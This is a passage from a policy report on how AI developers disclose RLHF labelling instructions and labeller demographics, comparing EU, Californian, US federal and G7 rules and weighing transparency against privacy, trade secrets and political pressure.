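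A company can also score highly without describing a workforce. In the 2024 edition, several companies disclosed new information about labour by stating that they used no human labour to create training data. That is useful to disclose, but it is very different from publishing labellers' instructions and pay rates.

### Did companies become less open?

The average score fell from 58 to about 41 partly because the 2025 edition covered a different group of companies, including four newcomers that scored between 14 and 32. The published changes for the nine companies in both editions imply that their average fell by only 5 or 6 points. Gains of 31 points for IBM and 16 for Writer offset much of the losses at Mistral, Meta and OpenAI.

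Even this comparison is inexact, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were revised and 55 were new. The researchers also made some criteria stricter, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information.

Meta's disclosure did decline, however. It had earned credit for disclosing instructions for creating data, but it did not for Llama 4. It had also published a technical report for Llama 2, but not for Llama 4. This is more worrying than the change in the average because it concerns the same company and nearly the same question.

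Companies also cooperated less with the researchers. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to report on their own practices, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers compiled reports for six other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public material. This probably lowered those companies' scores, because companies that write their own reports can add information that outsiders could not have found. OpenAI submitted its own report and still earned only one point for data acquisition.

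### What research papers report about labellers

Academic researchers usually have fewer trade secrets to protect than companies, but often omit the same information. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. It used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract what the papers reported about 2,667 labelling tasks.

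| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited labellers | 90.4% |
| Labellers' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Labellers' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Labellers' training | 18.7% |

Readers can usually find out where the labellers came from and how much they labelled, but cannot read the guidelines in about two thirds of cases. Papers omit the labellers' language proficiency and training even more often, but missing guidelines are probably the bigger loss, because the previous section ranked instructions as the most useful field.

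These percentages are approximate. To check the method, the researchers coded 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand and settled their disagreements through discussion. Gemini matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people working separately agreed with each other (79.2%). Whether guidelines were available was one of the harder questions to code, so the true figure could differ noticeably from 34.1%. The researchers found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation". Papers that emphasise human labelling may describe it better than most, so reporting across the whole field could be worse.

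No paper reported the labellers' political orientation for any of the 72 hand-coded tasks. It would have been irrelevant to many of them, but about a quarter of the 41 papers dealt with subjective or social topics, a category that includes hate speech, bias and political stance. In the larger collection, papers on these topics were slightly more likely to report labellers' recruitment and language proficiency, but their reporting was not consistently better. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on these topics report labellers' relevant background, such as age, gender, nationality and politics, but warn against collecting sensitive details that a study does not need.

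Papers described labelling in less detail when people judged a model's answers than when people created a new dataset. The papers in which people judged answers more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality checks. RLHF labellers do much the same task, but most of these papers used the judgements to evaluate a model, not to train one.

The audit also found no evidence that asking authors for more information led to a substantial immediate improvement in reporting. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, labelling and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details that its paper reported, then compared the scores after 2022 with a continuation of the earlier trend. Scores had been rising since 2018. They rose modestly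 in 2022 and then grew more slowly than before.

Researchers were publishing more evaluations of models, which tend to have worse documentation. This may explain some of the slowdown, but not all of it, because scores for evaluations and new datasets levelled off at about the same time. The checklist may just have formalized habits that were already spreading, partly because another major conference, NeurIPS, had introduced a similar one in 2021. With only four years of data before the change and four from 2022 onwards, it is hard to say what would have happened without it.

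The score also counts every relevant detail equally, so authors could raise it by reporting how many items they labelled and how they recruited labellers, without publishing the guidelines.

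## What law and public procurement require

None of the laws and official frameworks below requires a developer to publish its labelling instructions or its labellers' backgrounds. The European Union comes closest, but the most relevant details go only to regulators who request them.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the main rules as they stood on 27 July 2026. Developers must:

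- keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models. They still have to publish the summary. Authorities must keep whatever they receive under the article confidential.

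Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Its original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, requires developers to describe their training methods, main design choices, what the model is "designed to optimise for", and how they obtained and selected the data. Labelling could fall under several of these headings, but the annex never mentions it. A developer could probably describe RLHF in general terms and leave out the labellers. For models with systemic risk, the developer must also describe "alignment and fine-tuning" where applicable.

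The Act is more explicit about high-risk AI systems, such as software that filters job applications. The European Commission's *Annex IV* includes "labelling procedures" in the documentation for these systems. Lawmakers kept the phrase when they amended the Act in July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A system intended to influence how people vote would count as high-risk, but a chatbot does not become high-risk just because users ask it about politics. The high-risk duties are not yet in force because the amendments postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

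Article 53 lets the Commission amend Annex XI as technology develops, so it could add labelling procedures for general-purpose models without a new act of the European Parliament and Council.

### What European regulators can request

Developers can show compliance with Article 53 by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Those who do not sign it must show compliance by other adequate means. The Code's Transparency Chapter includes a Model Documentation Form on which developers describe the "methods and resources used to annotate data". The form doesn't define either term, but "methods" presumably includes labelling instructions and "resources" includes labellers.

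This answer must also cover how the developer obtained and selected its data and generated any synthetic data. Its recommended length is 300 words, which leaves room to mention that guidelines exist but hardly to reproduce them. Another answer, of about 400 words, describes the training process. The form's sample text mentions post-training on "a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (ten passes through the data) to align the model with human values. A developer that copied this sample would disclose that it used human preferences, but not whose.

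Only the AI Office and national authorities can receive the answer about annotation. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only items strictly necessary for the authority's work. The AI Office can also request other information it needs for its tasks, which could include the full labelling instructions. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, so a regulator could later check how a developer's account had changed.

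Companies that build on a model do not automatically receive the answer about annotation either. They can request further information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and signatories normally have 14 days to respond. A newspaper building a chatbot for its readers might argue that it needs to know how labellers judged political answers, but the developer could reply that a description of the model's behaviour is enough.

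The Code only encourages signatories to consider releasing some or all of their documentation to the public. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, welcomed the Code's reference to annotation but wanted more information about the labour involved.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a separate safety and security chapter for models with systemic risk. Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report containing a model specification. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) quotes the Code as requiring the specification to include the model's principles, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (standing instructions given with each conversation). The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security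 law requires otherwise. Under the Code, the developer publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

This report would show regulators what behaviour a developer wants, which may differ from what it told labellers to reward. The report may also cover few contested questions. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* argues that the specification is meant to help the AI Office judge whether a developer is managing systemic risks properly, so it must include the behaviour that matters for those risks. On that reading, a developer would have to include detailed rules about bomb-making but could leave out most of its rules about abortion. The list of topics the model should refuse might still reveal some political restrictions.

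### What the European public sees

Developers must use the European Commission's template for the public summary of training content. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers data from every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Human ratings fall under "Other sources of data", where the template's examples include datasets that people labelled for the developer and human data from reinforcement learning.

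The developer ticks a box to confirm that it used such sources and then describes them in a narrative. The template does not specify what the narrative must include. A developer might satisfy it by writing that paid contractors compared the model's answers, without saying how many contractors there were, where they were located or what instructions they received.

Developers have to be more specific about AI feedback. If they used a general-purpose model on the market to generate synthetic data, which includes AI feedback in reinforcement learning, they must name the model and link to its own summary if there is one. They must also provide some information about any unreleased models they used for this purpose. Readers may therefore learn which model rated the answers, but not what instructions it was given or what share of the ratings it supplied.

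The template also mentions "national/regional or demographic specificities of the training data", which developers should describe if the information is relevant and readily available. This refers to the data, not to the people who judged it. The distinction is less clear for demonstrations, which labellers wrote themselves, so a developer could reasonably mention where those labellers lived.

Developers have to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data they used in the same medium, such as text, so a public preference dataset may go unnamed. For a developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. If each of the roughly 162,000 comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 dataset contained 500 tokens, the whole dataset would contain 81 million, about 1/3,700 of the threshold. The developer could include it in a general description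 of smaller datasets, even if it strongly affected how the model handled contested questions.

The template is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and size is a reasonable test for that purpose. The European Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Labelling instructions arguably fit that description.

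The duty to publish has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began, so as of December 2026 a missing summary for a model from early 2025 is not yet a breach.

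Few developers published summaries of their training content in the first months. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that did not claim to be one. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It took place before enforcement began, so it is weak evidence of how these companies responded once fines were possible.

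The researchers scored the five documents on up to 242 points. Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, earned the highest grades, while Phi-4 earned a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Three of the documents scored 100% for transparency in the part that covers synthetic and other data, where human ratings belong. But the researchers measured how well developers had completed the template and excluded questions that didn't apply, so a developer could get a perfect score while disclosing very little about its labellers, or without having used any.

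### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites before making a generative AI system available to Californians. It applies to systems released or substantially modified since 2022. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning, so it covers preference data.

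The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data. It must also disclose any use of synthetic data. For datasets with labels, the developer must describe "the types of labels used". For RLHF data, the developer might write that the labels record which of two answers a person preferred, or a score from one to seven. The law does not require the developer to say who labeled the data or what instructions they were given.

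xAI sued California in December 2025 to block the law. It argued that the required disclosures would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak, in breach of the US Constitution, and that the law was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, partly because it had described its supposed secrets only in general terms. This was a preliminary ruling, so it did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

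### US federal procurement

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

Labelling instructions are an obvious place to look for such judgements. But the order lets vendors show openness through system prompts, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data. A vendor could therefore comply without disclosing the instructions it gives labellers.

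In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which explains how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. At a minimum, they should obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency that needs more detail can ask about training, including post-training, but the memorandum does not single out labellers' backgrounds or instructions. Vendors give the information to the agency buying the model, and the memorandum does not require them to publish it.

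This gives a buyer some leverage that the public lacks. An agency could ask whether labellers had rules for political answers and require a reply as a condition of the contract, but another agency could buy the same model without asking.

### The G7's voluntary framework

The Hiroshima reporting framework is voluntary. The G7 countries developed it to monitor their code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD launched it in February 2025. Participating organisations complete a questionnaire on topics such as risk management and transparency, and the OECD publishes their answers.

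One question covers how an organisation promotes data quality and reduces harmful bias in training and data collection. A developer could answer by describing its labellers and their instructions, or it could write only about filtering web text. It faces no legal penalty for leaving labellers out.

### Fields that no instrument reaches

The table compares these instruments with the nine fields of a useful disclosure set out earlier. "None" means no instrument expressly covers the field, although a developer could volunteer the information or a regulator might request it.

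| Field | Closest requirement | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | General description of annotation methods, in the EU form | EU authorities, on request |
| AI feedback | Models used to generate synthetic data, in the EU template | The public |
| Prompts and answers | General description of data sources, in the EU template and AB 2013 | The public |
| Aggregation | General description of data cleaning and filtering, in the EU form | EU authorities, on request, and companies building on the model |
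| Labels per item | None | No one |
| Disagreement | None | No one |
| Pool size and share of work | None | No one |
| Recruitment, screening and pay | General description of annotation resources, in the EU form | EU authorities, on request |
| Background | None | No one |

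## The case for and against publication

The law lets developers decide whether to disclose most information about labelling, so the dispute is over what they should publish voluntarily. The two sides often have different information in mind. A good argument for publishing the instructions given to labellers may not justify publishing a table of their ethnicities, and a privacy objection to that table is no reason to keep the instructions secret.

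### Contesting the choices behind an answer

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can train a model that suits everyone's preferences at once. Some people's preferences have to give way, and those people have a reasonable claim to know who decided this and why. OpenAI has accepted much of the premise, writing that no single individual, company or country should dictate how AI handles disputed views. Kirk and colleagues think it dangerous for small independent groups to make moral judgements that affect a whole society, and note that five people supplied half of the feedback in one 2021 project.

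A user who thinks a chatbot hedges too much about euthanasia can already complain about its answers. If the developer published its labelling instructions, the user could also object to the rule behind those answers, or show that the developer applies a different rule to a similar subject.

Knowing what labellers are told does not give anyone the power to change it. In 2023 OpenAI proposed a different remedy, letting users customise ChatGPT's behaviour within broad limits. If users can change a default they dislike, they have less need to know where it came from. But many people never change default settings, and the company would still decide the limits.

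There is also little evidence of how many users want this information. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that members of the public at a roundtable with OpenAI wanted more accessible information about how AI systems work. Only six people attended, and a plain explanation of the technology that never mentioned labellers could have satisfied them.

One argument for disclosure is that it lets users contest how data is labelled. This mainly supports publishing the instructions, because users can dispute a rule on its merits but have much less to dispute in a labeller's nationality.

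### Tracing causes and checking neutrality

Researchers want more detailed records. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges dataset developers to release each person's labels separately, preferably anonymously, and let users decide whether and how to combine them. It also recommends releasing labellers' social and demographic information "when viable to do so responsibly". Kirk and colleagues also want a coded identifier on every piece of feedback. Of the 50 papers they reviewed on steering language models, only nine documented their workforce well.

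Complete records would rule out some explanations for a model's behaviour, though they would not show how much the ratings changed it. They would also let outsiders check a developer's claim to be neutral. OpenAI said in a 2023 post that its guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, and that any biases that emerged were "bugs, not features". A critic who finds a political lean in ChatGPT cannot tell from its answers whether reviewers ignored this guideline.

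With the ratings, the critic could compare matched requests, such as one for a speech praising a left-wing politician and one for a speech praising a right-wing politician. Suppose labellers preferred the speech to a refusal 80% of the time for the first politician and 65% for the second. With 400 independent comparisons of each kind, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. This would be good evidence that the ratings were uneven, though the speeches might also have differed in quality. If there were no gap, the critic would have a reason to look at other stages of training.

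A developer could run the same check privately and publish the result, which would protect the labellers. But it would also choose which requests to match and which results to report, so outsiders would have to trust the developer on the point in dispute.

### Working conditions that damage the data

Poor working conditions can harm the model as well as the workers. One of the contractors who used AI to do the work told Cox that they "felt no joy in the work", and another deliberately picked bad answers to sabotage the training. Cox kept the contractors anonymous because they were not allowed to speak to the press. Under such rules, outsiders may learn about these problems only when a contractor speaks without permission.

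Publishing pay rates, time limits and rules on dismissal would help researchers look for a connection between working conditions and data quality. It would also let labellers compare the published rates with what they were paid.

These accounts don't show that better conditions would have prevented the cheating. Someone can cheat in a well-paid job, and the contractor who used AI described boredom, not low pay. InstructGPT's labellers were much more positive about their work, but they were a small team in close contact with the researchers. Even among them, six of the 19 survey respondents agreed that the task was repetitive.

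Even without public pressure, developers have a commercial reason to find bad data, though that reason is weaker when the damage is hard to see. Letting labellers discuss their conditions publicly, without revealing users' conversations, might expose more problems than publishing their average pay.

### One-person groups in InstructGPT's table

The main privacy worry is that somebody could identify a labeller and harass them over their ratings. Labellers judge answers about abortion, religion and war, and a stranger who dislikes an answer might blame one of them for it. There appears to be little public evidence of anyone harassing RLHF labellers, but this is only mildly reassuring because so few people know who the labellers are.

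Seven of the ten nationalities in InstructGPT's table appear to represent one person each, which shows how easily such a table can identify members of a small team. Combining countries into regions helps less than one might expect.

| Region | Inferred number of people | Nationalities |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 5 | Four Bangladeshis, one Indian |
| Southeast Asia | 4 | Four Filipinos |
| North America | 4 | Three Americans, one Canadian |
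| South America | 3 | One Brazilian, one Colombian, one Uruguayan |
| Europe | 1 | One Albanian |
| Africa | 1 | One Zimbabwean |

A common precaution is to publish a figure only if it covers a minimum number of people. With a minimum of five, South Asia is the only region OpenAI could list. It could combine the other regions into the Americas, with seven people, and "everywhere else", with six. But the second group would put four Filipinos together with an Albanian and a Zimbabwean, so readers could learn almost nothing from it about its members' likely views.

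Age is easier to protect. The table has one person aged 55 to 64, but combining everyone aged 35 or over gives a group of five, alongside five people aged 18 to 24 and nine aged 25 to 34. The single nonbinary respondent is harder to hide, because if OpenAI left out that row but published the total and the counts of men and women, anyone could find the missing number by subtraction.

A group of one is not automatically a serious breach. *Ontology for Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Privacy in Brazil* (2023) distinguishes three risks:

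- **identity disclosure**, where someone finds out which person a record belongs to and so learns everything in it
- **attribute disclosure**, where someone learns particular facts, which may help them infer who the data describes
- **association disclosure**, where someone learns only whether a person is in the dataset.

Suppose a former colleague knows that the InstructGPT team had exactly one Zimbabwean. The table shows that this person answered the survey, which is association disclosure. Because all 19 respondents said they were glad to have done the work, the colleague also learns the Zimbabwean's answer, which is a fairly harmless case of attribute disclosure. If all 19 had complained about their pay, the same reasoning could have exposed the person to an unhappy client.

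The table does not reveal the Zimbabwean's age or gender, because OpenAI published each characteristic separately. Cross-tabulating them would have been much riskier, because the gender, nationality, age and education groups in the table can combine in 450 ways. Most of the 18 people who gave a nationality would probably have been the only person with their combination. Breaking down religion by nationality would have revealed the religion of anyone who answered the religion question and was the only person from their country.

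OpenAI therefore took a small risk by publishing the table. Publishing the same details for each labeler, along with their rankings, would have been much riskier.

### Larger pools and coded records

Cox describes projects that can include more than ten thousand contractors, and simple totals expose far less about individuals in a pool that size than in a small one. A nationality that makes up one eighteenth of the pool is one person among InstructGPT's 18 answers, but about 560 people out of 10,000. To reach a minimum group size of five, a nationality needs a 28% share of the smaller pool but only 0.05% of the larger one.

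Aggregate figures protect contractors' anonymity less as the breakdown gets finer. Outsiders would ideally know the ages and nationalities of the people who judged each topic, but 50 nationalities, 20 topics and three age bands make 3,000 combinations. If each of the 10,000 contractors worked on one topic, the average combination would contain about three people. A developer could publish age by topic and nationality by topic in separate tables, which would leave larger groups in each.

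Individual records need a different kind of protection, and several studies suggest that researchers could do without the demographic details in them. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) models disagreement using only who labelled which item, and presents this as a way to protect labellers' privacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) warns that extra information about labellers can be irrelevant and may violate their privacy. It also shows that researchers can model up to 5,002 individual labellers, compared with 18 and 82 in earlier work. Modelling more labellers can reduce the privacy risk, but only if researchers combine the individual predictions effectively afterwards.

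Replacing labellers' names with codes can still leave someone identifiable, even in a large pool. If a labeller tells a friend about one memorable prompt, the friend can find it in the data and use its code to look up all of that labeller's other judgements. A developer could limit this search to one topic by giving each labeller a different code for every topic. Researchers could then check whether someone was consistent about immigration, but not whether the same person was lenient about immigration and strict about religion.

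*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual labels with anonymised codes is usually low-risk. Its labellers are mostly professionals who gave informed consent, and it recommends random codes, only loose links to institutions and times, and a release agreement that forbids misuse. This approach is sensible for medical images, since a doctor's label on a chest X-ray reveals little about the doctor, but a labeller's preferences among answers about abortion may reveal a great deal about the labeller.

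Publishing the exact time of each rating would help researchers match it to the instructions in force, but would also make labellers easier to identify. The developer could instead publish the version number of the instructions for each rating, which would give researchers most of what they need.

The risk of identifying people from published metadata can be low. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) checked eight datasets with privacy tools and found two potentially identifiable people among 3,662 participants. The result does not carry over directly to labellers, whose freelance profiles may already give their country and previous work, but it does show that a developer can estimate the risk before release.

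Sondeck and Laurent (2025), in *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets*, propose judging re-identification risk by how easily someone could carry out an attack, how much it would hurt the person affected, and how exposed each attribute already is. By that approach, a labeller's nationality would deserve attention because others may easily know it, and their judgements on abortion would because disclosure could harm them.

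Labellers can also agree to more openness. *A View From Somewhere* (2023) published the age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity of each MTurk worker who judged the similarity of faces. All of them had consented, and the researchers replaced their MTurk identifiers with random ones. For *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets* (2023), researchers asked blind people about sharing their study data. Ten of them had little or no worry about re-identification, but those who did worry strongly opposed attaching demographic details. Neither study involved people judging political answers for a company that could stop giving them work, so a developer would need to ask its own labellers.

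### Data-protection law

The details that bear most directly on contested questions often have the strongest legal protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to use data that reveal ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinions or sexual orientation only under a listed exception, such as explicit consent. Age, gender and nationality are not subject to this restriction, but they are still personal data when they concern an identifiable person.

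Labellers must consent freely to a survey, but they may doubt that they can refuse one from the company that pays them. A developer could reduce the pressure by making the survey voluntary and having an independent body run it. But people with unpopular views might then skip the question about politics, and the results would miss some of the variation the survey was meant to measure.

The GDPR does not cover anonymous statistics, so it does not generally prevent a developer from publishing totals. The developer must still collect the answers lawfully, and totals for a very small group may not be anonymous. Coded records remain personal data for a developer that holds the key linking each code to a person, as developers usually do.

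The ratings themselves may also be sensitive. Under descriptive instructions, labellers give their own opinions, so their choices about a topic such as abortion could reveal their religious or political beliefs. These records may therefore need more legal protection than those made under prescriptive instructions, where labellers apply a detailed rule and their choices mostly show how they understood it.

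Asking different questions can reduce the problem. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that people's answers about their online preferences were very useful for predicting how they would rate text. The researchers considered these questions less invasive than asking about characteristics that can attract discrimination, such as sexual orientation. The answers help researchers predict ratings, but the public can't use them to find out whether the pool included any Muslims.

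A developer can still publish its instructions if it removes the names of staff and users. Labellers' privacy would therefore be an unconvincing reason to withhold all information about the labelling process.

### Trade secrets and help for evaders

Developers treat their training methods as valuable secrets. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that a cyberattack on the vendor Mercor exposed personal data and training methods. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigating. A company would probably pause work with any hacked supplier, so the reaction is only modest evidence of the methods' value.

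The extent of the Mercor breach is uncertain. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* says that hackers posted samples, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor's spokesperson did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' and contractors' data. According to The Next Web, a class action over the breach affects more than 40,000 people. Keeping information unpublished does not protect labellers if a vendor stores it badly. The breach is also a reason not to collect sensitive details without a clear use for them.

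The strength of the secrecy argument depends on what would be disclosed. A competitor with the full instructions and the preference data could save time and money, and might copy much of a model's manner. It would gain almost nothing from knowing that three people judged each political comparison or that the labellers earned a certain wage. Developers who describe their secrets only in general terms make it hard to tell these cases apart, which was one of xAI's problems when it tried to block California's training-data law.

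IBM's high score on the transparency index partly counters claims that disclosure would ruin a business. Wan and colleagues found that IBM disclosed information on six indicators that no other company satisfied. They conclude that differences between companies mostly reflect how much each prioritizes transparency. Although IBM's business differs from that of most chatbot developers, its example means they should have to explain which disclosures would hurt them.

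Publication could also help people evade the rules. If instructions explain exactly where a safe chemistry answer becomes a dangerous one, someone can use them to write requests that stay just on the permitted side. Labellers can also exploit what they learn about how their work is checked. An internal document that Cox obtained told reviewers not to explain why they suspected a labeller of using AI, because it is "easier for them to hide if they know what you look for". Publishing a screening test would let candidates learn the expected answers.

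These are good reasons to withhold particular passages and test questions, but they apply poorly to political rules. Learning that ChatGPT will argue either side of a tax debate does not help a user get around its safeguards. OpenAI released only the part of its guidelines on political and controversial topics, which shows that a developer can publish its political rules and withhold the rest.

### Political pressure and misleading tables

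Published instructions would give politicians specific sentences to attack. A company might then weaken a sound rule to avoid controversy, or publish vague instructions and give labellers the real guidance in private chats.

A 2025 dispute about Apple shows that secrecy does not remove this pressure. Politico obtained guidelines for people who evaluate Apple Intelligence, the company's AI system, and reported that Apple had changed them after Donald Trump's election. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the reported changes concerned diversity programmes, vaccines, elections and Trump himself. MobileSyrup (2025) reports that the new guidelines call for more care with such topics.

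The evaluators worked for Transperfect, a subcontractor with about 200 people on the project in Barcelona. AppleInsider reports that the new guidelines dated from March 2025 and that both companies denied any change in "policy", though neither denied that Apple updates its guidelines.

If Apple had routinely published dated versions of its instructions to labelers, readers could have checked the wording without relying on a leak. They still could not have known why it changed, since a company may add a topic because of political pressure or because users have started asking about it. A short public explanation of each change would help, though a company that gave in to pressure might not admit it.

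Pressure could also affect hiring. If a published table showed that most of a developer's labellers were young graduates from a few countries, politicians might demand more conservatives or fewer foreigners. Some of these demands could be reasonable, because a narrow pool of labellers can miss real disagreement. But the developer might start choosing labellers to make the table look good rather than for their careful judgement, and hiring by ethnicity or religion may be illegal.

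Tables can also mislead well-intentioned readers. They may commit the ecological fallacy, treating a group's average as a guide to each member, or misread the numbers. The ethnicity percentages in InstructGPT's table add up to about 116% because respondents could choose more than one answer. The 19 respondents seem to have made 22 choices, so adding the rows would count some people twice.

A developer can fix some of these problems by publishing clear notes, each group's share of the work, and a statement of what the labellers were supposed to do. The notes would not stop a hostile reader from quoting one percentage out of context. This objection is therefore a reason to publish the instructions before the demographic table, and not to publish the table alone.

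### Testing the model instead

One could argue that who labelled the data and what they were told do not matter if people can test the finished model, because users are affected by what a chatbot writes, not by who rated an earlier version. Tests also cover influences that labelling records miss, such as pretraining data, and they do not expose any labellers. If a model treats both sides of a debate fairly, a lopsided labeller pool has apparently done no harm there, and a balanced pool would not excuse unfair treatment.

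This is probably the most serious objection to extensive disclosure, and it is right about which evidence to look at first. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is politically biased should start by asking it political questions.

Tests of a model cover only the questions that someone thought to ask. If a model leaned a certain way on 1% of political prompts, a random sample of 300 would include none of those prompts about 5% of the time. On average it would include only three, which could easily look like noise. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model trained to respond safely to Holocaust denial will not necessarily learn how to handle denials of vaccine efficacy. Knowing which topics labellers covered could help outsiders decide where to test.

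Published tests have transparency problems too. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a good score might partly reflect training on similar material. Independent testers can write their own questions, but the developer may change the model before they finish.

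Some people also care about how a developer reached a decision, even when they accept the result. Suppose two chatbots give the same balanced answers about a border dispute, but one developer consulted people on both sides and the other took its wording from one of the governments. The answers would pass the same tests, yet a user could reasonably trust the first developer more to handle the next dispute. Someone who cares only about the current answers can reject this argument, but must then accept learning about changes in the developer's policy only after they have affected users.

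### Partial disclosure

A developer could publish some useful information without identifying anyone, such as the number of labels per comparison, its rule for resolving disagreements and the share of ratings on each topic that came from AI. Agreement rates by topic are also fairly safe to publish if enough people worked on each topic. For more sensitive information, developers can publish less detail, delay publication or restrict who sees it.

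| Option | What outsiders could learn | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cell sizes | Make-up of the larger groups | Labellers with rare backgrounds | Small minorities disappear from view |
| Delayed release | Complete instructions, eventually | Current tests and a temporary commercial lead | The model may have changed or gone out of use |
| Redacted instructions | Rules on political and moral questions | Dangerous details and anti-cheating checks | Readers cannot judge what is missing |
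| Auditor access | Whether specific claims are true | Individual records and trade secrets | The public must trust the auditor |
| Researcher access under agreement | Patterns in individual ratings | Most labellers' privacy | A leak or a badly chosen group of researchers |

Minimum cell sizes suit a project with thousands of labellers much better than a team of 40. A developer should also apply the minimum to each topic. A developer with a very small team would do better to publish no nationality table and have an auditor check any claims it wants to make about the pool.

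Delaying publication helps protect commercial secrets but does almost nothing to protect labellers' anonymity, because the only Albanian on a team could still be identified a year later. A delay can also leave readers with an outdated version, as happened with the guidelines OpenAI released in 2023. A developer could release political rules as soon as they take effect and withhold test questions until it stops using them.

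Redaction works best if readers can see where it happened. The developer could keep the headings and give a reason for each removal, such as "weapons" or "screening questions". An auditor could then confirm that the missing passages contain no rules on political topics. Without that check, a developer could remove the instruction that best explains the model's behaviour.

Auditors can also answer questions that would be risky to settle in public. One could confirm, for example, that no labeller supplied more than 5% of the ratings on any political topic, or that the developer removed nobody for holding a minority view. The public would get a short answer without seeing personal records. But the usefulness of an audit depends on the questions asked, so outsiders should have some influence over them, and the auditor needs enough independence to report an embarrassing result.

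Researchers given access would be more likely than auditors to find problems nobody had thought to check for. The access agreement could forbid attempts to identify labellers, require secure storage and allow publication only of results that cover enough people to keep individuals anonymous. It should also let researchers publish unwelcome findings without the developer's approval. A developer that chooses the researchers can favour friendly ones, so an independent panel would be better placed to decide who gets access.
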